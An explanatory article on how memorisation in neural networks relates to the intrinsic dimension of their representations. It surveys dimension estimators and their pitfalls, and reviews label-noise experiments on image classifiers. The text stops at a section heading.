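# Memorisation and the dimension of neural representations

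## What it means to memorise, and what has a dimension

One claim about neural networks is that the examples they memorise lie in regions of lower dimension than the examples they handle by generalising. Dimension here means, roughly, the number of independent ways something can vary. An image generator that can only reproduce one photograph cannot vary the picture at all, so its only possible output is a single point, which has dimension zero. A generator that has learned what street scenes look like can move the car, change the weather or repaint a door, and each independent change adds a dimension.

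Ross, Kamkari and colleagues (2024) put the claim in this form in *A Geometric Framework for Understanding Memorization in Generative Models*. The case of the single photograph also has an exact counterpart in theory. *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models* (2026) shows that every output of a simple linear generator trained on one example matches that example perfectly. In other cases, whether the claim holds depends a good deal on what "memorised" and "dimension" mean, and researchers have used both words in several senses.

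### From an input to a point

A neural network is made of layers of units. Each unit computes one number, its activation, from the numbers in the layer before. For a given input, the activations of all the units in a layer, listed in a fixed order, form an activation vector. This vector is the layer's representation of the input. If a layer had only two units, each representation could be plotted as a point on a graph, with one activation on each axis. A layer with 4,096 units needs 4,096 axes, which is too many to draw, but the distances between points can still be calculated.

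The number of axes is called the ambient dimension, and it can be very large. In *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019) studied the image classifier VGG-16, whose input has 150,528 coordinates, one for each colour value of each pixel. The ambient dimension is 802,816 after the first group of layers and 4,096 near the output. A thousand images produce a thousand points in each of these spaces.

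The points rarely fill the space around them. A thread lying in a room is in three-dimensional space, but one number, the distance from one end, is enough to locate a bead on it. Locating a point on a crumpled sheet of paper takes two numbers. Mathematicians call such shapes manifolds. Up close, a manifold resembles flat space with some number of dimensions, however much it bends overall, and that number is its intrinsic dimension.

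According to the manifold hypothesis, real datasets with many coordinates, such as collections of photographs, lie on or near manifolds of far lower dimension, because real data obey constraints. Pixels chosen at random almost never make a face, and each independent constraint a face must satisfy removes one direction in which the picture could change. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, describe the hypothesis as still debated, although many researchers credit it with part of the success of deep learning. They also discuss a looser version, in which the data lie on several disconnected manifolds, for example one for each kind of object, that may differ in dimension. Doimo (2025), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, applies the idea to the layers of a network, where describing the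 points in a layer typically takes far fewer coordinates than the layer has activations.

Text fits the hypothesis less well because one word cannot change gradually into another, and Ross and colleagues accept that the hypothesis does not apply directly to language. Studies of language models usually avoid this problem by measuring activation vectors, which are lists of real numbers whatever the input.

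Neuroscientists use the same geometry to describe brain activity. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) reviews recordings in which the activity of many neurons stays near a low-dimensional manifold. In one experiment it describes, animals controlled a device through electrodes, and the experimenters then changed how the device translated neural activity into movement. The animals could learn the new translation if it required activity patterns on the existing manifold, but not otherwise. At least in that experiment, the manifold was more than a by-product of correlated recordings.

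### How experimenters decide that something is memorised

Memorisation, broadly, is fitting or reproducing particular training examples in a way that does not generalise to new ones. An experiment requires a test for it, and the tests for classifiers, image generators and language models have little in common.

The usual way to study memorisation in classifiers is to corrupt the training labels. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave training images random labels. Standard networks fitted these labels but did no better than chance on new images. A random label has no relation to the image, so a network can only fit it by storing something about that particular example. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) accordingly adopted a working definition of memorisation as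 "the behavior exhibited by DNNs [deep neural networks] trained on noise".

Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021), in *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks*, adopted the definition but randomised only a fraction of the labels. They call the relabelled images permuted examples, and they call the same images restored examples when analysing them under their true labels. Restoring the labels does not change the network or its activations.

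With this method, the experimenter knows which examples the network had to memorise, but the damage is artificial. Arpit and colleagues found that networks behave differently on real data than on noise, and that even a network trained on random labels makes some use of patterns the images share. A finding about permuted examples may therefore not carry over to, say, one odd photograph in an otherwise clean dataset.

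Image generators can copy their training images, so memorisation is judged by resemblance. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) classes a generated handwritten digit as memorised if its distance to the nearest training image falls below a threshold. This works for whole copies but fails when a model copies only part of a picture, such as a poster's layout but not its colours, because the result can be far from the original pixel by pixel. For their experiment on small photographs, Ross and colleagues used two distance measures to shortlist images, then sorted these by eye into exact copies, partial copies and images that were not memorised.

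Sorting the images by eye matters because Ross and colleagues also propose to understand memorisation as a model having too few dimensions at a point. If they had used that criterion to pick out the memorised images, those images would have had low dimension by definition. They also count more images as memorised than some earlier authors do, since they include those that a perfect model would reproduce too. For example, a prompt that names Hokusai's "The Great Wave off Kanagawa" leaves little room for any other image.

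The standard test for language models is to split a training text in two, prompt the model with the first part (the prefix), and check whether it continues with the second part word for word. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) call this verbatim memorisation and distinguish it from factual memorisation, where a model can answer questions about something that appeared in its training data only as documents. Factual memorisation carries over to new questions, so it is closer to generalisation in the broad sense given above. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) describes a looser test, used by some researchers, that accepts a continuation if few enough edits would turn it into the original.

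A model can continue a training text correctly by guessing well, without having memorised it. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) therefore compare training texts with similar texts that the model never saw, and count a training text as memorised only when the model gives it a higher probability than its predictability can explain. This correction matters for short passages. One model they tested reproduced ten-token endings (a token is a word or a piece of one) of unseen Wikipedia text about 24% as often as endings from its training data. They also distinguish memorisation from extraction, because a model can give a training text a probability far above chance and still be very unlikely ever to output it.

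### Memorising and generalising in the same network

None of these tests sorts whole networks into those that memorise and those that generalise. One network may need to do both, just as a learner of English can form "jumped" by a rule but has to memorise "went". Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, model this situation mathematically. Most training labels follow one hidden rule, the rest are random, and the learner isn't told which are which. They then measure separately how well the learner applies the rule to new inputs and how well it recalls the random labels. A network with more capacity than the rule requires can use the spare capacity to memorise the random labels, though how well it does both depends on its design and on how strongly training penalises complicated solutions.

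The two can overlap on a single input. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on four-digit additions and falsified 5% of the answers. The model learned to reproduce nearly all the training answers, both true and false, and to solve nearly all the sums it had not seen. For a falsified sum, Du and colleagues could still read the first digit of the correct answer from a middle layer about half the time, before the last layer produced the memorised wrong one. So evidence of memorisation may depend on the layer examined as well as the example.

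### What has the dimension

"The dimension of the representation" sounds like one quantity. In practice researchers have measured at least six.

- All inputs at one layer. Each input gives one point, and the question is how many dimensions the whole cloud has. Ansuini and colleagues compare networks in this way, using about 2,000 training images from all categories.
- One class at one layer, for instance every image labelled "cat". This cloud is the class manifold. Stephenson and colleagues measure a hundred of them, with fifty images in each. Ansuini and colleagues also use single classes when they follow dimension from layer to layer, so the object can change within one paper.
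- The neighbourhood of one point. This gives the local intrinsic dimension, which can differ from one example to the next.
- The outputs that a generator can produce, known as the model manifold. Ross and colleagues compare its local dimension with that of the data manifold, the set on which the true data lie.
- The tokens of one text. A language model gives every token its own activation vector, so a single paragraph already makes a cloud. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) relates the dimension of a text sequence to the chance that a model memorises it. Schulte and Rügamer describe another common choice, which is to keep only the vector of the last token in each prompt, and that produces a cloud of whole prompts.
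- The weights, meaning the numbers that training adjusts. A point is now one complete setting of the network, and the dimension is the number of free adjustments that training has available. *Memorization for Good* (2023) uses it to ask how many free parameters a language model needs in order to memorise random data.

The dimension of the whole cloud of points and the dimension of each class can move in opposite directions. For example, a layer with two units might represent three classes: cats, dogs and ships. Before training, the points from all three classes lie mixed along a straight line, so the whole cloud and each class are one-dimensional. Training then pulls each class into a tight cluster and places the three clusters at the corners of a triangle. Each class now has a dimension close to zero, while the whole cloud has gone from one dimension to two.

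Now suppose the labels were random. The network gathers the images labelled "cat" at one corner, whatever they show, so the images that actually show cats are scattered over all three corners. If we group the activations by training label, each group is a tight cluster with almost no dimension, but if we group the same activations by what the images show, each group spans the plane.

Similarly, a generator that has stored a thousand unrelated photographs and can produce nothing else has local dimension zero at each photograph, but the thousand points together can span up to 999 dimensions. Storing more photographs should also require more degrees of freedom in the weights, because unrelated photographs share no rule that would allow more compact storage.

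### Three senses of dimension

The same set of points can have different dimensions, depending on which kind is measured. A coiled spring made of thin wire has intrinsic dimension one, because you can only move forwards or backwards along the wire. Its effective linear dimension is the number of straight directions that account for most of its spread, which is three for a spring about as wide as it is long. Ansuini and colleagues interpret a large gap between the two dimensions as a sign that the points lie on a strongly curved shape.

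The two also respond differently to stretching. A flat rubber sheet stretched to a thousand times its length, with its width unchanged, is still a surface, so its intrinsic dimension is still two. But its effective linear dimension drops to about one, because nearly all of its spread is in one direction. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) points out that the measured intrinsic dimension would also be one in such a case, because any measurement uses only a finite sample of points.

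The last sense of dimension concerns linear classifiers, which separate classes with a flat boundary. Only the outermost points of a class, the ones the boundary would touch, affect where it can go. Stephenson and colleagues consider many random ways of dividing the classes between the two sides. As the arrangement of the other classes changes, the boundary touches a given class at different points, and the dimension of that class reflects how many directions those points spread over. A flat boundary pressed against the coiled spring touches only the outside of the coil, as if the spring were a solid cylinder. If nearly every image in a class lies along one line and a few outliers stick out far in other directions, the outliers hardly change the overall spread, but the boundary still has to go round them.

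## How the dimension of a set of points is estimated

A finite set of points has no intrinsic dimension of its own. *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues, 2025) points out that a single curve can be drawn through all of the points, so the set could be called one-dimensional. The dimension being estimated is that of whatever the points came from, such as all the representations a layer would produce from every possible photograph. An experimenter has perhaps two thousand of these representations and must infer the dimension of the whole from how they are spread out. Formulas for doing this, called estimators, use either the distances between neighbouring points or the variance of the points in different directions.

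### Counting neighbours

If points are scattered evenly along a line, doubling the distance we search from one of them doubles the number of neighbours we find. On a flat sheet we find four times as many, and in a solid block eight times as many. In general, the number of points within radius r grows as r^d, where d is the dimension, so we can find d from the counts at two radii. For example, if a point has 10 neighbours within distance 1 and 80 within distance 2, then d = ln(80/10) / ln(2/1) = 3.

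Ma, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Dimensionality-Driven Learning with Noisy Labels*, use a version of this idea for a single point. Let F(r) be the probability that another randomly chosen point lies within distance r of it. Now enlarge the radius by a small fraction ε. The two-radius formula becomes ln[F((1+ε)r) / F(r)] / ln(1+ε). As ε shrinks, the top approaches ε·rF′(r)/F(r), where F′ is the rate at which F grows, and the bottom approaches ε. This leaves

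LID at distance r = rF′(r) / F(r).

If F(r) = c·r^d, then F′(r) = c·d·r^(d−1), and the quotient r·F′(r)/F(r) is exactly d. The constant c, which depends on how crowded the region is, cancels. The local intrinsic dimension of the point is the limit of this quotient as r goes to zero.

In practice nobody knows F. Levina and Bickel (2004), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, instead used the distances from a point to its k nearest neighbours, and chose the d that makes those distances most probable. Write R for the distance to the k-th neighbour and r₁, r₂ and so on for the distances to the nearer ones. If the density of points is constant within this ball, each nearer neighbour has probability (r/R)^d of lying within distance r, so its distance has probability density d·r^(d−1)/R^d. Multiplying these k−1 densities, taking the logarithm and setting its derivative with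 respect to d to zero gives

estimated d = (k−1) / Σ ln(R/rᵢ).

Most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface, so most neighbours are at a distance close to R. The logarithms are then close to zero, and the estimate is large.

An estimate from one point is noisy. Binnie and colleagues give its variance as d²/(k−3) when the estimator divides by k−2 to remove a small bias, where d is the dimension and k is the number of neighbours. With 20 neighbours, the standard deviation is about a quarter of the dimension. Researchers therefore average the estimates from many points. Levina and Bickel took the ordinary mean, but maximum likelihood for the whole set leads to the harmonic mean, which Binnie and colleagues describe as significantly better when k is small. Local estimates of 5 and 20 have an ordinary mean of 12.5 and a harmonic mean of 8, so two studies could report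 different dimensions for the same set of points.

### TwoNN

The formula above assumes constant density out to the k-th neighbour. Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, weakened this assumption as far as possible by using only the first two neighbours. Ansuini and colleagues applied the resulting estimator, TwoNN, to image classifiers.

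In d dimensions, a ball centred on one of the points that just reaches its nearest neighbour, at distance r₁, has volume ω·r₁^d, where ω is the volume of a ball of radius 1. A larger ball with the same centre just reaches the second-nearest neighbour, at distance r₂, so the shell between the two has volume ω(r₂^d − r₁^d). If the points are scattered at random with constant density, the volumes of the small ball and the shell are independent draws from the same exponential distribution, which also describes waiting times between random events. The shell is therefore more than t times as large as the small ball with probability 1/(1+t).

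Now let μ = r₂/r₁. Dividing the two volumes cancels ω, and their ratio is μ^d − 1. So μ exceeds a value m exactly when the volume ratio exceeds m^d − 1, which has probability 1/m^d. Differentiating gives the probability density of μ:

f(μ) = d·μ^−(d+1), for μ of at least 1.

The density of the points has dropped out, and only the dimension remains. For N points, the log-likelihood is N ln d − (d+1) Σ ln μᵢ, and it is largest at

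estimated d = N / Σ ln μᵢ.

Suppose four points have the ratios 1.1, 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0. Their logarithms are 0.095, 0.182, 0.405 and 0.693, which add up to 1.376, so the estimated dimension is 4/1.376, or about 2.9. Strictly, N−1 should replace N to remove a small bias. This lowers the estimate to 2.2 for four points but makes almost no difference for two thousand.

By the same formula, half of all ratios are above 2^(1/d), which is 1.41 in two dimensions, 1.035 in twenty and 1.007 in a hundred. In high dimensions the estimate therefore depends on very small differences between distances, and a few large ratios can make it badly wrong.

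Facco and colleagues guard against this by ranking the ratios, leaving out the largest 10%, and fitting a straight line to the rest. The slope of the line is the estimated dimension. For 2,500 points from a heavy-tailed distribution in 20 dimensions, where a few points are far from the rest, the estimate was 6.05 with every ratio included and 22.16 after trimming. For a uniform 14-dimensional cube, trimming barely changed the estimate, from 14.09 to 13.91.

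The ambient dimension has little effect on the estimate, because the estimator uses only the distances between points. Ansuini and colleagues placed artificial data of known dimension in a space with 100,000 coordinates and found no significant loss of accuracy. Random error is also modest. For N points of dimension d it is roughly d/√N, which is about 2% of the dimension for 2,000 points and 14% for the fifty images in one of Stephenson and colleagues' classes. The serious errors occur when the points don't fit the estimator's assumptions.

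### Noise and the choice of scale

A sheet of paper looks two-dimensional at a scale of centimetres but three-dimensional at a scale of micrometres. Noise gives a cloud of points a similar thickness. Facco and colleagues placed 50,000 points on a plane and added slight noise in 20 other directions. For subsamples of around 1,000 points, TwoNN gave a dimension of two. In larger subsamples, the nearest neighbours were closer together, so noise eventually made up much of the distance between them and the estimate rose.

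This suggests testing the estimate by repeating it on smaller and smaller random subsets and looking for a range of sizes over which it stays constant. For 1,032 handwritten 2s, each an image of 784 pixels, Facco and colleagues found that the estimate held steady at 13.4 for subsets of 300 to 500 images. The full set would have given a higher estimate because of noise. Ansuini and colleagues ran the same test on a network's representations of 1,440 rendered views of 3D objects, and their estimates were stable over a wide range of subset sizes.

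The test has a price, which is that small subsets give uncertain estimates. Gride, the estimator that Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2022) introduced in *The generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator*, keeps all the points and looks at more distant neighbours instead. It typically compares the distance to the 2k-th neighbour with the distance to the k-th. Under the same assumption of constant density, the probability density of this ratio is proportional to

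d·(μ^d − 1)^(k−1) / μ^((2k−1)d+1).

With k = 1, this is the TwoNN formula again. For larger k, the best d has no simple expression, but Doimo notes that a computer finds it in a fraction of a second.

Denti and colleagues compared the two methods on 5,000 noisy points along a spiral in three-dimensional space. The true dimension is one, because a single number fixes each position before the noise is added. TwoNN gave 2.99, with a confidence interval from 2.91 to 3.08, so the interval was narrow and in the wrong place. Cutting the data to five points brought the estimate down to 1.7, but with an interval from 0.7 to 4.4. Gride gave these results on the full set:

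| Neighbours compared | Estimated dimension |
|---|---|
| 2nd and 4th | 3.01 |
| 100th and 200th | 2.70 |
| 250th and 500th | 1.56 |
| 750th and 1,500th | 1.00 |

The estimate in the last row is right, but it requires roughly constant density out to the 1,500th neighbour, and that neighbourhood holds almost a third of the data. *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification* (2024) describes the same trade-off between resistance to noise and the need for even density, and selects a neighbourhood size for each point separately. The true dimension of a real dataset is also unknown, so we can't check which row to trust. For language models, Schulte and Rügamer average six Gride estimates, from the first and second neighbours to the 32nd and 64th, so their result mixes several scales.

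### Counting directions of variance

The linear measures describe the overall shape of the cloud and ignore neighbours. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. The variances along these directions are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, a table of how each pair of units varies together. These variances are usually very unequal, so we learn little by counting every direction that has any variance. Del Giudice (2020) explains effective dimensionality as the number of perpendicular directions of equal variance that would be equivalent to the actual unequal ones.

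One such measure is the participation ratio, the square of the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. If the eigenvalues are 4, 1 and 1, their sum is 6 and the sum of their squares is 18, so the participation ratio is 36/18 = 2. Three equal eigenvalues would give exactly 3. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, call it a soft count, because adding a tiny eigenvalue barely changes it, whereas a strict count would go up by one.

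Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, proposed another measure. They divide each eigenvalue by the total, which gives 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 here, and treat the results as probabilities. Their entropy, −Σ p ln p, is 0.868, and the effective rank is e^0.868, or about 2.4. This is the effective rank of the covariance matrix. Some researchers instead apply the formula to the table of activations, whose singular values are proportional to the square roots of these eigenvalues. For this example, that gives 2.8.

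A third convention is to count the directions needed to explain 90% of the variance. The first two directions explain only 83%, so the count is three. The same cloud therefore has a linear dimension of 2, 2.4, 2.8 or 3, and published figures are comparable only if they use the same convention.

### Curved sheets

Like the coiled spring, a circle has an intrinsic dimension of 1 but a higher linear dimension, with a participation ratio of 2. Other closed curves can have much higher participation ratios. For example, a curve can have the hundred coordinates cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t and so on up to cos 50t and sin 50t, where t is an angle. If t is spread evenly around the circle, these coordinates have equal variance and are uncorrelated, so the participation ratio is 100, although the points still lie on a single closed curve. Adding a hundred coordinates built the same way from a second,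 independent angle turns the curve into a sheet with an intrinsic dimension of 2 and a participation ratio of 200.

Ansuini and colleagues measured the representations of images in the last hidden layer of VGG-16, taking one image category at a time. They needed about 200 principal components to capture 90% of the variance, but TwoNN estimated the dimension at about 18.

A poor estimate from TwoNN could also produce such a gap, so they checked for this. They generated points from a Gaussian distribution with the same covariances as the real representations in that layer. These points had the same linear spread as the representations but no curvature. TwoNN gave a far higher dimension for the Gaussian points, which kept growing with the sample size, whereas the estimate for the real representations stayed low and stable. This is good evidence that the representations are curved, even if 18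 isn't exactly the right dimension.

The choice of measure also affects what an experiment can detect. The number of principal components followed much the same pattern across the layers of VGG-16 whether the network was trained or had random weights. The TwoNN estimates rose and then fell across the layers of the trained network but were nearly flat in the random one. An experimenter who counted only principal components would have missed this effect of training.

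### Too few points

Neighbour-based estimates need many points, and the number needed rises steeply with the dimension. For N points in d dimensions, the typical distance to the nearest neighbour shrinks as N^(−1/d), so halving it takes four times as many points in two dimensions and nearly 17 million times as many in 24.

In *Derivation of the Sample-Size Scaling of TWO-NN Intrinsic-Dimension Estimates*, Capelli (2026) tested TwoNN on a simulated molecule whose true dimension is known. He described each configuration by the distances between ten atoms, which can vary in 24 independent ways. TwoNN gave 7.6 for 100 configurations and 15.6 for 200,000, with no plateau in between. The largest error term shrinks as N^(−2/d), where N is the number of configurations and d is the dimension, so halving it in 24 dimensions takes about 4,000 times as much data. Capelli fitted curves of this form and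 extrapolated from them, obtaining values between 23.5 and 25.3. These simulations show that sample size can affect TwoNN's estimates, although Chun and colleagues describe the method as unaffected by it.

Such slow growth also weakens the subsampling test. In 24 dimensions, a sixteenfold increase in the number of points reduces the main error term by only about a fifth, so an estimate that is still drifting steadily can appear to have levelled off over a narrow range of sample sizes.

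For the same reason, Capelli warns against comparing estimates from samples of different sizes. If an experimenter measured 500 correctly labelled images and 50 mislabelled ones, the mislabelled group could appear to have a lower dimension just because it is smaller. *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality*, from March 2026, addresses part of the problem by calibrating its formula to the sample size. Using equal numbers of points is a simpler precaution, though it doesn't remove the underlying error.

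That error is usually an underestimate. Ansuini and colleagues found TwoNN accurate up to about 20 dimensions and advise treating higher estimates as lower bounds. Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021), in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, explain that when the number of points is fixed, the density is less likely to be constant out to the second neighbour in high dimensions.

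Neighbour-based estimates can fall far short of the true dimension. In *Local Hessian Spectral Filtering for Robust Intrinsic Dimension Estimation*, Osada (2026) tested two other neighbour-based methods on artificial data of dimension 900. Principal component analysis applied to small neighbourhoods was off by 891, which corresponds to an estimate of about 9. A set of neighbours can't span more directions than it has members. The error was the same in ambient spaces of 1,024 and 3,072 dimensions, so the cause was the high true dimension, not the number of coordinates. Estimators based on generative models don't need to search for neighbours, but they also make errors.

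Schulte and Rügamer show that underestimation grows sharply with the true dimension, so estimates of high dimensions are too close together. They also prove that the usual rise in estimates across a network's early layers can't reflect the true dimension.

To save computing time, Ma and colleagues look for each point's neighbours only within a random batch of 128. They note that this works only if the batch is large enough for those neighbours to be close to the point. With ten equally common classes, a batch contains about thirteen images of each, so a point's twenty nearest neighbours must include images from other classes. The estimate then depends partly on how the classes are arranged. It can still be useful to track during training if the batch size stays the same, but it may be far from the dimension of the surface near the point.

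The linear measures also suffer from small samples. Chun and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, the usual estimate of the participation ratio follows

1/estimate ≈ 1/(number of inputs) + 1/(number of units) + 1/(true value).

With 50 images and 4,096 units, the standard calculation gives about 33 for a true dimension of 100 and about 40 for a true dimension of 200. With 2,000 images, it gives 93 and 174. The estimates are too low because the calculation includes products in which the same image or the same unit appears more than once. A corrected estimator leaves these products out. If the whole layer has been recorded, the estimator can correct for the choice of images alone.

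Noise spread evenly over all units has the opposite effect, pulling the participation ratio up towards the ambient dimension. *Through the Looking Glass*, a 2026 paper on transformers, the architecture behind most language models, reports that the variance of this noise differed by a factor of seven hundred between the training runs it compares. A gap that wide could by itself make the measured dimensions differ.

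### Near-duplicates

Large training sets often contain several copies of the same picture or passage, perhaps cropped or compressed differently, and models memorise these duplicated examples most often. Including the copies in the set of points lowers the estimated dimension, so memorised examples can appear low-dimensional only because they were duplicated.

In the earlier example, the first point had neighbours at distances 1.0 and 1.1, giving a ratio of 1.1. If a near-copy of this point lies at distance 0.01, the copy becomes its nearest neighbour and the old nearest neighbour becomes its second. The ratio rises to 1.0/0.01 = 100, and its logarithm rises from 0.095 to 4.6. If the other three ratios stay the same, the sum of the logarithms rises from 1.376 to 5.886, and the estimated dimension for these four points drops from 2.9 to 0.7.

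Copies distort the estimate most in high dimensions, where ordinary ratios are close to 1. For 1,000 points in 20 dimensions, the logarithms should add up to about 1,000/20 = 50. If ten of the points each have a near-copy a hundred times closer than their nearest neighbour would otherwise be, those ten contribute 46. The total rises to about 95.5, and the estimate falls from 20 to 10.5. The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

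| True dimension | Estimate if 1% of points have a near-copy | Estimate if 5% do |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 10.5 | 3.6 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 4.0 |

With 5% of points affected, clouds of 10 and 50 dimensions are hard to tell apart. The calculation leaves out a small effect in the other direction. A third point close to a pair of copies may have them as its first and second neighbours at almost equal distances, which gives it a ratio near 1.

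An estimate for a single point is even more easily distorted. In 20 dimensions with 20 neighbours, the logarithms in the maximum-likelihood formula add up to about 0.95. If one of those neighbours is a near-copy of the point, a hundred times closer to it than the farthest neighbour is, the sum rises to 5.5 and the estimate falls from 20 to about 3.5.

Exact copies are easier to notice, because the distance to the nearest neighbour is then zero and the ratio can't be calculated. *Probing the Geometry of Viable Froggatt-Nielsen-like Flavor Textures*, a 2026 particle-physics paper that uses TwoNN, checks for them. It also warns that resampling with replacement, a standard way to obtain error bars, creates exact copies. Drawing subsets without replacement avoids this.

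Facco and colleagues' trimming removes the effect as long as fewer than 10% of the points have copies, since those points have the largest ratios. Gride can skip a single copy by starting at the second neighbour, but a picture that occurs a hundred times would require starting beyond the hundredth. The most direct remedy is to remove copies before measuring. They should be identified by comparing the inputs, not the representations, because a network can also give two very different photographs almost the same representation. This lowers the estimate too, but it is a genuine property of the network.

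## Classifiers trained on wrong labels: local and global dimension rises

In 2018, Ma and colleagues reported that the local intrinsic dimension of image classifiers' representations rose as the classifiers fitted wrong labels. A year later, Ansuini and colleagues found that the dimension of the whole cloud of points also rose. If memorised examples always lay in low-dimensional regions, we would expect the dimension to fall in both experiments. The networks are small or old by current standards, but researchers still cite both results as evidence that low dimension goes with generalisation.

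### Local dimension during training

Ma and colleagues trained a 5-layer convolutional network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and a 12-layer one on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories. They trained each network once with correct labels and once with 40% of the training labels replaced by randomly chosen wrong ones. During training, they estimated the LID of test images in the second-to-last layer, averaging over ten batches of 128 images.

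With correct labels, the average LID fell while test accuracy rose, then both levelled off. With 40% wrong labels, LID also fell at first, though not as far. It then climbed steadily, and test accuracy dropped. Ma and colleagues saw similar trends in a 6-layer network trained on photographs of house numbers and a 44-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories.

The timing fits Arpit and colleagues' earlier finding that networks learn shared patterns first and memorise noise later. On this reading, LID falls while the network learns what cats have in common and rises once it starts to fit the cats labelled "ship".

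### Mislabelled images as outliers

Ma and colleagues explain the rise by following a single mislabelled training image, such as a cat labelled "ship". Its representation starts out among the other cats. Training pushes it towards the ships, so ships gradually replace cats among its nearest neighbours. But it still differs from them in the ways that cats differ from ships, which makes it an outlier in its new group. The region around it then needs extra dimensions to accommodate it.

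An outlier can have a high estimated LID even if the group it joins has very few dimensions. Suppose the ships lie evenly along a straight line, and a point at the end of the line has its twenty nearest neighbours at distances 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 1.00. The maximum-likelihood formula gives a dimension of about 1. If the point moves away along the same line until those neighbours are at distances 9.05 to 10.00, the ratios between the distances are all close to 1, and the estimate jumps to about 19, although everything still lies on one line. A rise in LID may therefore mean that points have become isolated, not that they vary in more directions. Ma and colleagues caution that LID is influenced by the dimension of the underlying manifold but not equal to it.

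Their measurements don't test the explanation directly either. The test images have no training labels, so the network never memorised them. When Ma and colleagues later measured batches of training images, they averaged the correctly and incorrectly labelled ones together. The experiment shows that the layer as a whole changed when the network began to memorise, but not that the memorised images had a higher LID than the others.

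### Training that reacts to the turn

Ma and colleagues used the rise as an alarm. Their method, Dimensionality-Driven Learning (D2L), computes the average LID after every epoch, meaning one pass through the training data. If the value is more than two standard deviations above the average of the preceding epochs, the method restores the network from the epoch before. From then on, it trains on a mixture of the given label and the network's own prediction:

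training target = α × given label + (1 − α) × predicted label

α = exp(−(i/T) × current LID / lowest earlier LID)

Here i is the current epoch and T is the total number of epochs. Halfway through training, if LID is 1.5 times its lowest value, α is exp(−0.75), or about 0.47. If the network predicts "cat" for the cat labelled "ship", the target becomes 47% ship and 53% cat, which weakens the pressure to memorise the wrong label.

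The table gives test accuracy with 40% of labels wrong, averaged over five runs. Forward correction, a rival method, adjusts the network's predictions using a matrix that describes the label errors.

| Dataset | Standard training | Forward correction | D2L |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 68.5% | 94.9% | 98.5% |
| House numbers | 62.9% | 79.1% | 82.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 73.5% | 82.8% | 83.4% |

D2L greatly improved on standard training, but on CIFAR-10 it was barely better than forward correction. When the CIFAR-10 labels were correct, D2L performed almost the same as standard training (89.4% against 89.3%).

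Some of these gains may come from the formula giving less weight to the given labels as training goes on, which makes them weaker evidence about dimension. Even if LID stayed at its lowest value after the alarm, α would be 0.61 halfway through training and 0.37 at the end. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) describes other common ways to spot wrong labels, which use the size of an example's loss (the network's error on it) or how often the network learns the example and then forgets it.

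Low dimension didn't guarantee high accuracy in these experiments. With 60% wrong labels on CIFAR-10, another rival method produced representations with low LID but had low test accuracy. Ma and colleagues concluded that this network had underfitted, meaning it had learned too little.

### Dimension from layer to layer

Ansuini and colleagues measured how dimension changes from layer to layer in 14 networks already trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in about a thousand categories. They applied TwoNN to 500 images from each of seven categories, one category at a time. In the VGG and ResNet families, the average estimate rose to between 100 and 120 in the first 20–40% of the layers, then fell to around ten at the output. A value near ten makes sense because ten yes-or-no coordinates are enough to give each of 1,024 categories a different code.

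They suggest that the early rise comes from removing irrelevant variation such as brightness. To test this, they added a random amount of brightness to each MNIST image, the same for all its pixels. This stretched the data along one direction, and the estimated dimension of the input fell from about 13 to 3. A small network that had shown no early rise on the original digits now showed one. As with the stretched rubber sheet, the estimate had fallen but the true dimension hadn't. This fits Schulte and Rügamer's proof that the usual early rise isn't a rise in true dimension.

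The layer at which dimension peaks depends on the data. Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *Pre-processing and Compression*, trained six networks on two-class tasks from eleven datasets. On average, the peak came 57% of the way through the network for natural images and 35% for medical images. For prostate scans it came almost immediately, so dimension fell through nearly the whole network.

To study the link with generalisation, Ansuini and colleagues measured the dimension of the last hidden layer, just before the output, using about 2,000 training images from all categories together. The estimates ranged from about 12 for ResNet-152, one of the most accurate networks, to about 25 for AlexNet, the least accurate. Across the 14 networks, lower dimension went with lower test error (correlation 0.94).

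They then trained a small network on MNIST with randomly shuffled labels, and it memorised every label, reaching zero training error. Dimension had fallen towards the output with the true labels, but with shuffled labels it grew considerably through the second half of the network and almost reached the maximum possible for the ten-unit output layer. The two runs also differed in length and other training settings, but these alone are unlikely to explain such a large difference in how dimension changed across the layers.

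Ansuini and colleagues, like Ma and colleagues, measured test images. One possible reason for the high dimension is that a network that has memorised random labels has no consistent answer for a new digit. Two similar 7s may resemble different training images and receive unrelated outputs, so the test images scatter over many combinations of the ten output values. Each memorised group could still be compact.

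### Whether a high dimension reveals memorisation

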